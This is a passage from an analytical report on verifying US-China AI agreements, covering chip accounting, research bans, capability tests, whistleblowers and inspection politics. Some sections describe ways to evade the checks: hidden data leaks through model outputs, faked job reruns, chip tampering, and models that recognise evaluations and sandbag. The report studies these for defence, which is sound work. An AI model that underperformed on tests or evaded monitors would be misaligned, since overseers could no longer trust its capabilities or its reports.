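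In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted computer. It shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours this approach because anyone can check the proof without trusting a hardware manufacturer, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) judges it too expensive for commercial use. A proof would also show only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else.

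### Inexact reruns and repeated work

Two runs of the same job can give slightly different answers even when nobody is cheating. Computers round off numbers, and when many chips add up their results, the order of addition affects the rounding. In training, these differences grow with each step. Inspectors who demand an exact match will accuse honest companies, but accepting small differences could let some cheating go undetected.

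Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden information this allows in inference. Each token, or fragment of a word, that a model sends to a customer could carry about a tenth of a bit of hidden information without failing a rerun. A data center with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak a terabyte, enough to hold a large model, in less than three days.

This problem has shrunk since Shavit wrote. Several inference systems now give identical results every time if the hardware, software and grouping of customers' requests are the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek released software that does this for its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Companies would have to record all these conditions, but a mismatch would then be much stronger evidence of cheating. Most of this progress concerns inference, and large training jobs remain harder to rerun exactly.

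A company could also hide work by claiming to have repeated a job that it did only once. Large training runs crash often, so a company may honestly have to redo several hours of work. Rerunning the job would not reveal a false claim, because the result would be the same whether the company had done it once or twice, and the company would have gained chip time that its records seem to explain. If 5 per cent of the work in the example hall were false repetition, the company would have the equivalent of 5,000 chips for hidden work, enough to reach the cap in about six days. Baker and colleagues include duplicated operations among the problems that this kind of accounting must solve. Inspectors could compare the claimed crashes with the power readings and investigate any site that repeats much more work than similar ones.

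A company could also try to forge a transcript that passes the spot checks. When Shavit published his design, researchers had already shown how to fool an early version of such checks, and he left a provably secure version as an open problem. He thought inspectors might gain an advantage by keeping some of their tests secret, since the company has to commit to its transcript before learning how they will examine it.

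### Tampering with the chips

Functions built into chips, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, could give the most detailed evidence, because the chip has direct access to the code and data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have already developed or announced some of the necessary features. These include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from the owner of the machine. The UK AI Security Institute has used these features in a pilot project with Anthropic to test models confidentially.

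These features mostly protect customers' data. Under a treaty they would face much stronger attacks, because the company has the chips in its own building and could have a government's help in breaking them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that held a high-level certificate. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Some flaws are permanent because nobody can change the hardware after manufacture. To illustrate the possible cost of replacing flawed chips, Baker and colleagues use the example of four million H100s, about as many chips as Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

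Most physical attacks on a chip damage it in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, according to Shavit, so a company that tampered with many chips would risk exposure whenever inspectors examined a few at random. These checks are less useful against a purely digital attack, or against a backdoor that was in the chip when it left the factory.

A secure processor next to the AI chip avoids some of these problems. The best-known proposal of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, seals both in a case that would disable the chip if opened. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

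### Leaving the chips off

Chips that are supposed to be idle are the easiest to check. Inspectors can disconnect them, seal the racks and put a meter on the power line. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, so even 1,000 of them running in a hall that should be idle would draw about a megawatt, which an ordinary meter would detect. Inspectors would not have to examine code, compare records or protect secrets.

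The drawback is that the owner loses all use of the hardware. Shutting down a hall of 100,000 H100s, at $30,000 each, would leave $3 billion worth of chips idle. The government could also expel the inspectors, restore the power and use the chips for a breakout. Moving the chips to another country or destroying them would reduce this danger.

Chips could also shut themselves down. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controls the permissions could use them as a weapon, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

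| Method | Assurance | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions inside chips | Very high if secure, poor if broken | Possibly replacing millions of chips | Basic versions on sale, but not proven against states |
| Secure processors or taps beside chips | High if they see all the relevant data | Up to one device per chip, and some redesigned hardware | Mostly designs |
| Power sensors and outside cables | Good for large violations, weak for small ones | Sensors, storage and a trusted cluster | Sensors tested on single chips; gateway simulated |
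| Switching chips off | Very high until inspectors leave | All the work the chips would have done | Usable now, given access |

A treaty that took effect soon would have to rely mainly on counting chips, keeping many of them switched off and giving inspectors generous access to the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that generous access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could allow more computing as better verification devices passed realistic tests. The most useful next test would be a complete trial in a working data center, with a skilled team trying to hide a training run from inspectors who don't know whether there is one.

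## Can limits on research and on model capabilities be checked?

Even if inspectors could account for every operation that every declared chip performed, they would not know how capable the resulting models were, because algorithms keep improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three a year. A laboratory that trained one model a year at 9 × 10^23 FLOP would never break the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But if algorithms improved at the estimated rate, its fourth model would be about as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* explains that researchers call this larger figure effective compute. Power meters and chip registers do not measure it.

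Compute records can also miss a strong model that a company keeps for its own staff. They may show an approved training run that ended in March, but not that engineers have since given the model better tools while customers still use an older model. They also don't show what a model is working on, because inventing a better training method and answering customers' questions are both inference.

### What a research ban would forbid

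The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work over many sites or evade the caps, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. A treaty body would class each activity in these fields as either banned or controlled, which means it could continue under monitoring. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The ban would also cover funding, teaching, hosting and publishing banned work, so a company could not escape it by dividing a project between countries.

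The boundary of permitted research is hard to define. A team improving a medical model may find a method that improves every model, and may not realise this at first. MIRI has acknowledged that it does not yet have a good working definition. Without one, two honest states could accuse each other of breaches that neither intended.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban, however they define the forbidden research. It lists 28 measures, five of which discourage or prevent such research rather than detect it.

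| Target | Measures | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must already know about the organisation |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and on what people ask models to do | Hidden chips escape them |
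| Spread of dangerous knowledge | 3 | Better security for models, algorithms and data | State spies may already have copies |

In automated code review, for example, an AI system could read all of a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

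Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and rogue academics. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. A criminal law would do much less against a state project, whose researchers would be working on their government's orders. It helps that few people can do this research, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands by Scher's estimate.

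Scher thinks whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed statements from staff would be easy to introduce, while most checks on chips need more development. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects, and automated checks to be best for declared companies. He is unsure how easy a ban would be to verify, and considers secret data centers the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression.

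### How much hardware a new idea needs

New ideas do not come only from large data centers, which would make a research ban harder to police. MIRI has cited a study in which about two-thirds of the algorithmic innovations used less computing capacity than 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. On that evidence, even perfect enforcement of the chip rules would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

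Barnett, who also works at MIRI, did the study. He catalogued 36 innovations that developers used in pre-training, the main phase of training, for two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the speed of the hardware and the total computing used. MIRI read the two-thirds figure off his chart. In the text, he gives a lower point on the same curve, where about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

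The sample is small, and some of the papers did not give enough detail for an estimate. It leaves out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all work on post-training. Barnett counted only published experiments, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale, so the research used more computing power than he estimated. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so they might need less than the published experiments did.

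The amount of hardware used to develop innovations also roughly doubled each year in Barnett's sample. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 would be a much greater obstacle than it would have been for the innovations in the study.

Many ideas also need to be tested at large scale before anyone can tell whether they work. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method introduced in 2019. Researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post summarising a study of past innovations, attributes 91 per cent of the efficiency gains at a scale of 2 × 10^23 FLOP to two changes that help large models most. One was the switch from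 an older design to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about 28 hours. A hidden team could therefore make an equally important discovery on one machine, but it would need far more computing power to find out how valuable the discovery was and to benefit from it.

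### The list of approved methods

The draft treaty is meant to catch such a team when it needs more computing power. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI expects the list to start with all the major known methods, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

Before a run of this size, the developer would give inspectors its code, its training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They could not take any data away. The treaty body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors would also need to rerun parts of the training to confirm that the chips had run the code the developer provided.

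The list would be most useful against a team with a good idea and very few chips, because the team would have to test the idea in a monitored data hall. A state with 1,000 hidden H100s would not need to do so, because it could pass 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours without showing its code to anyone.

A developer could also improve a model by changing only its training data, for example by using carefully chosen problems written by a stronger model. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated data, but says that improvements in data could be hard to define and detect.

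### When AI systems do the research

The 2025 draft treaty assumed that existing models were not obviously good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By June 2026, Scher thought AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect.

In a declared data center, a second AI system could read every request and response, and flag any that looked like forbidden research. A user might evade it by breaking the research into harmless-looking questions. Inspectors could instead let chips run only models from an approved list, but they would first have to be confident that those models could not do the research. Scher also suggests preventing anyone from training models capable of the research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data.

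Governments may accept close monitoring of AI systems more readily than of people, since it raises fewer legal objections. But a state can copy a model any number of times, and inference needs relatively few chips. A covert project today needs hardware and rare experts, whom intelligence agencies can watch, but once a model can replace those experts, the project will need only the hardware and a copy of the model.

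### Certifying a capability test

If inspectors can't see all the research, they can test the models that come out of it. If a model is much more capable than its permitted training would explain, that suggests someone has found a new method. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, because researchers can't reliably predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model. Even as a clue, the result is useful only if both sides trust that the testers had the right model and drew out its full ability, and that nobody changed the results.

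Proving that the tested model is the one in use is the easiest of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip calculates a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and again in everyday use. If the two hashes match, the model is the same. Inspectors can also compare the tested weights with those at the end of a training run they have checked.

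In late 2024 the paper estimated that this would take one to four years to develop. At that point, Nvidia's version for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and according to the paper, existing chips probably could not resist a determined state. Companies also often change a model between the outside test and its release, so the hashes would no longer match. A secure log of every change could show how much the released model differed from the tested one.

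Even if the hashes match, the company could still have a third, stronger model that it uses only internally, where a test like the road test that exposed Volkswagen couldn't detect it. Intelligence agencies might infer that such a model exists from unexplained economic or military gains. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this may not work for AI research and cyber operations, which are the hardest uses to see from outside and among the most worrying.

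Drawing out a model's full ability is harder. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem in 2 per cent of its attempts. Testers who let it try 20 times have a 67 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while a user who makes 500 attempts and can recognise a correct answer will almost certainly get one. Better tools, more working time or a little extra training could raise the success rate further. A developer might also deliberately make the model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore need permission to retrain the model, and sometimes to examine its internal workings. Even then, according to the paper, it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

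To protect the results, both governments could approve the test program beforehand and have the chip that runs it sign the output. The questions must stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to fail them. If the hardware isn't trustworthy, inspectors could watch the tests in person or repeat a sample of them in a data center that both sides trust.

Even an authentic test result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, noted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem gets worse when testers evaluate groups of AI systems that act on their own rather than single models.

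### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and other researchers have since tried to detect this awareness inside models and control it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) continues that work, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well frontier models recognise evaluations. Scher, citing 2026 documents from Anthropic and Meta, concludes that the field lacks tests that remain reliable as evaluation awareness increases.

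A model that recognises a test may or may not deliberately underperform on it. If it does, its developer could report a misleading result in good faith. If a model later proves far more capable than its tests suggested, that is therefore weak evidence that its developer lied.

Suppose that one developer in ten is dishonest. Dishonest developers produce misleadingly low results on capability tests 80 per cent of the time, and honest ones do so 20 per cent of the time, because their models hold back or the tests are poor. When inspectors discover a misleading result, the chance that the developer was dishonest rises from 10 to 31 per cent. That is enough to justify an investigation, but if inspectors accused developers on this evidence alone, more than two thirds of those accused would be innocent.

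An investigation could look at whether the developer had trained or told the model to do badly on the tests. It could also compare the test results with records of the model's ordinary work. If company engineers had relied for months on an ability that they had told testers the model lacked, an innocent explanation would be much harder to believe.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work on a project can reveal its purpose, which chips and test scores often don't show. An engineer may know that the model being tested is not the one her colleagues use, or that a project described as medical is really about general training methods.

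The more people who know about a secret project, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, a project known to 300 people would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within a year, compared with 26 per cent for one known to 30. In practice, staff do not decide independently, because the same loyalty or fear can silence all of them. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet the West went about fourteen years without a decisive defector from it. AI systems that replace researchers will also reduce the number of people who could talk.

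A state can punish an informant afterwards, but it could also block or alter the message, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out. Ordinary tools for private communication, such as Tor, do not protect someone whose computer the state has secretly compromised or whose screen is in view of a camera. The paper suggests private visits to the inspectors instead. If only informants went, or if they stayed longer than others, the state could identify them, so every employee would have to make a visit of the same length. This could work for a laboratory, but hardly for a company such as the chipmaker TSMC, with around 100,000 staff.

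Staff may also not know that their employer's declaration is false, because they have never read it. Inspectors could interview employees, show them the relevant parts and ask whether these match their work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives international inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher and colleagues would allow a researcher's own government to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government in front of its officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety, which would make honest answers much more likely. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Inspectors might still use a suspicious reading to decide where to look next.

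Under the draft treaty, governments could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten whistleblowers or their families, and secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not apply to their reports. Other countries would offer them asylum and help them travel. These promises would do little for someone whose government would not let her leave, so her relatives might need to be abroad before she spoke.

Paying informants could also help. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty leaves payment optional, because a government may see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

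### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who works at a company every day doesn't have to wait for an employee to risk reporting a violation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft treaty would place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose permitted work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

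AI companies have begun trying something similar. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the groups can get access to unfinished models, source code and training data, and can talk to staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, including in internal use, which outside testers normally can't see.

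thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had pledged. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Treaty auditors would need to report such conversations to the treaty body without the company's agreement, or the company could keep an employee's warning from the other governments.

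Companies have also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work to prevent leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An employee with something to report would probably not do so in front of a company observer. Payment can also compromise auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, which is part of Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

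Even well-placed auditors depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and the public evidence does not show who is right. A treaty would have to specify in advance what staff may tell an auditor. Otherwise, a company could punish an informant for breaking a confidentiality rule, and inspectors could not easily prove retaliation.

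## How much inspection would rival states accept?

Most checks on data centers and laboratories require a government to let in a rival's inspectors or their instruments. The inspectors will learn more than whether the government is complying. A Chinese engineer searching an American data center for a forbidden training run would also see where its power comes in, how its guards work and perhaps how its owner trains models.

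### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons is that the access needed to prove compliance can also show an enemy where to strike. Arms races are expensive, and two states could usually keep the same balance with fewer weapons on each side. But each needs proof that the other is complying, and sometimes no level of access gives enough assurance without revealing too much.

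The illustrative payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how this can rule out a deal. Restraint is worth 60 to each side and a race 40, so neither will accept inspections that expose secrets worth more than 20. With no penalty for cheating, inspectors need a 0.67 chance of catching a breach in time. Suppose that each 0.1 of that chance exposes secrets worth 2 to the inspected state, whether or not it is cheating. Adequate inspection then exposes secrets worth about 13, and both sides gain from the agreement. If each 0.1 exposes secrets worth 4, the total is about 27, and both would rather race. The most inspection they would then accept gives a detection chance of 0.50, which is enough only if a state caught cheating also faces a penalty of 20.

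Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They found evidence in all three that the trade-off had undermined arms control.

Saddam Hussein's officials had good reason to worry about exposure, which gave them a motive to obstruct UN inspectors even where they had no weapons to hide. American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left, and their targets included the organisations that protected Saddam. A few months later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to listen to Iraqi military communications.

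Historical cases can show that leaders feared exposure, but it is harder to show that they would otherwise have signed an agreement. A state that intends to cheat will also complain about espionage, and its complaint may sound exactly like an honest one.

### Silos, fermenters and data centers

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare modern weapons technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, since inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and other military work. Close inspection reveals more when a technology is deeply integrated.

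An August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks applies both scales to AI. It repeats Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can see, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI data centers fall between the two.

| Technology | Can outsiders recognise forbidden use? | What else might inspectors see? | What states have agreed |
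|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in fixed silos | Usually, from satellites | Little | Numerical limits, first in 1972 |
| Biotechnology | Rarely, even from inside | Commercial processes and defensive research | A ban without inspectors |
| AI data centers | They can see large buildings, but not the work inside | Commercial models, intelligence and military work | No limits |

AI's position on the first scale depends partly on the cap. Under Shavit's method, inspectors would have to examine more than a hundred times as many chips to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP as to enforce one of around 10^26. A low cap makes AI more like biotechnology, because inspectors would have to spend much more time among a company's secrets.

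Governments could reduce the integration by moving secret work into separate buildings that inspectors never enter. Those buildings would also be the best places to hide a forbidden training run, unless they held too few chips for one. A training run on a thousand H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a month, but under a cap of 10^26 each side could keep that many chips secret at little risk to the other. Inspectors would still have to verify that no more than a thousand chips had gone into the buildings.

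### Three inspections or seven

A state that accepts inspection in principle still has to decide how much doubt about the other side's compliance it will tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven, down from about 20 earlier.

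Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred each year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A seismologist could calculate these percentages but could not say which was high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 20, seven visits would deter a cheat and three would not, but with no penalty, neither number would.

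As War on the Rocks points out, both numbers were political judgments. President Kennedy needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, where critics thought seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev said he had needed to persuade his own colleagues to accept three. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

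A first AI agreement might cover only what each side can check from outside, such as very large data centers. Such an agreement would be easier to sign, but it would push competition towards whatever it left out.

### When better analysis reveals more secrets

War on the Rocks argues that satellites, sensors and automated analysis can let states verify more while intruding less, but that they also extract more secrets from the same data. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical secretariat monitor them. The agreement would set no cap, but it would give each side warning of what the other was building. That is attractive only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent.

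Suppose a company's data centre reported every hour how many of its 100,000 chips were busy. The reports might reveal an undeclared training run. They would also show a rival state when each large run began, how often it crashed and when it ended, so the rival could guess when the company's next model would be ready. Its analysts could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might find in data it hands over today.

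The essay therefore proposes "filterability". Equipment and institutions should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore the rest would not be enough. According to the essay, nobody knows whether filterability is possible against a determined state.

In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA specialists tried a similar approach to nuclear inspection. They worked on equipment that would measure radiation from a sealed container of weapons plutonium and show inspectors only a green or a red light, so that they would learn whether the contents matched the declaration but not the weapon's design. Each side had to be sure the other had not rigged the equipment to leak secrets or give false results, and the governments never put it into use.

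Filtering can also delay the evidence. A company could replace its hourly reports with one signed statement every three months that no run had passed the cap. This would protect far more of its secrets, but news of a breach might come months late. That delay would be short enough at the start of the pause in Gan's model, but too long if a few weeks of forbidden training gave a lasting advantage.

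The trade-off is mildest for chips that are switched off, which is a reason to shut down many chips and inspect the remaining work more lightly.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, concludes that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions falls largely in this second area, so the subject Trump and Xi found easiest to agree on may be among the hardest to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop inspections before technical limits do.

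### A joint paper from both countries

Researchers from the US and China have begun to work on the problem together. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives an example of such a claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: the model running on certain chips is the one that passed agreed tests.

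Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking claims and stress that the methods vary in maturity. The examples and ratings in the table come from other work.

| Approach | Example | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Outside evaluators inside an AI company, such as Apollo Research at OpenAI | In use, but not by a rival state |
| Proof-based | A zero-knowledge proof that a company ran an agreed test correctly | Possible for small computations, too expensive for the largest models |
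| Infrastructure-based | The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed to record a data center's traffic | Simulated in software |

Sending inspectors into laboratories is the most mature approach, and it also exposes the most, because inspectors remember what they see. Proofs would expose the least, because the other government would see only the result, as Lawfare explains. But proofs can't show whether a state has a hidden site, so inspectors with access would still be necessary.

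Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, and point to a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Two years later their governments agreed on how to verify a treaty they had signed in 1974 but never ratified, which limited the size of nuclear tests. The experiment worked partly because it concerned one narrow question, the size of an explosion.

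*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. The joint paper could help with this, but its authors do not speak for their governments. They write that any practical arrangement will need more research, more testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

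### What Washington, Beijing and the companies want

The American government currently shows little interest in an agreement that would need inspectors. Trump rejects global regulation and, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and a government that expects to win has more to lose from letting a rival see how its AI works.

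Some American experts also favour less ambitious cooperation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise want technical exchanges instead of an arms control deal.

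Sheehan argues that technical talks can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, even if nobody trusts its promises. This is plausible, and such talks need very little access. But they offer no protection against feigned compliance, because a government can understand a danger and still run a secret project. The Soviet scientists who developed biological weapons, for example, did so even though they understood the danger of germs better than most people.

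Beijing mainly fears that safety rules will protect America's lead, since a pause that began today would leave China in second place. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

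Chip inspections would give Beijing a more specific reason to worry. If China declared all its AI chips, the serial numbers would help American investigators trace the smuggled ones, of which there may be hundreds of thousands. Beijing might therefore leave smuggled chips out of its declaration even if it had no plan to build a forbidden model. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would remove this motive, but Washington would have to forgive breaches of its own export controls.

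Despite its suspicion, China does not refuse all inspection. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an advocacy group, quotes Xi calling for "technological monitoring" to guard against abuse, but the quoted passage does not specify who would do the monitoring. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside Chinese agencies. But as one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, China chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection. In the 1990s talks on a complete nuclear test ban, it insisted on a high threshold for surprise visits, and the treaty requires 30 votes on a 51-member council to approve one.

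Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American safety terms have also served as industrial policy by shielding some firms and justifying export controls. But she also writes that neither China nor the United States can rely on the other's promises, and that verification must be continuous, independent, jointly designed and prepared for cheating. In her view, who designs the tests matters as much as how intrusive they are.

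AI companies accept some outside scrutiny if it comes from their own country. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports, quoting the White House, that the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies went further in July, calling on the government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

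Chinese companies face more scrutiny from the state and less from independent outsiders. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of public AI services, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times.

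Even if leaders agreed on inspections, they might have nobody to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The US government's main testing center has agreements with the leading laboratories but cannot block a release. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British equivalent.

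Secrecy complicates even the choice of a threshold. According to Asia Society, a US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark for judging whether a model has advanced cyber abilities, because publishing the threshold could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. If a treaty limited the same abilities, the United States would have to agree on a threshold with the country it most wants to keep this information from.

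### Countries that host the chips

An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover chips in other countries. Suppose a company trained a model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP in each of three countries, continuing each time from where it had stopped. Each host country would see a run below the 10^24 FLOP cap, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^24. Inspectors who visited all three sites might not realise that the runs produced one model unless they could compare the records.

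Host governments could demand those records, but many want the investment that data centers bring and may not check closely. Washington has more leverage because American companies design most of the advanced chips. In mid-November the United States and nine partners, including India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Malaysia, which features in several smuggling investigations, was not among them. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

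Export checks could provide some of the tools for monitoring these countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. The method does not reveal the AI model or the data. The paper suggests that using it for export controls would be a useful trial for wider AI agreements.

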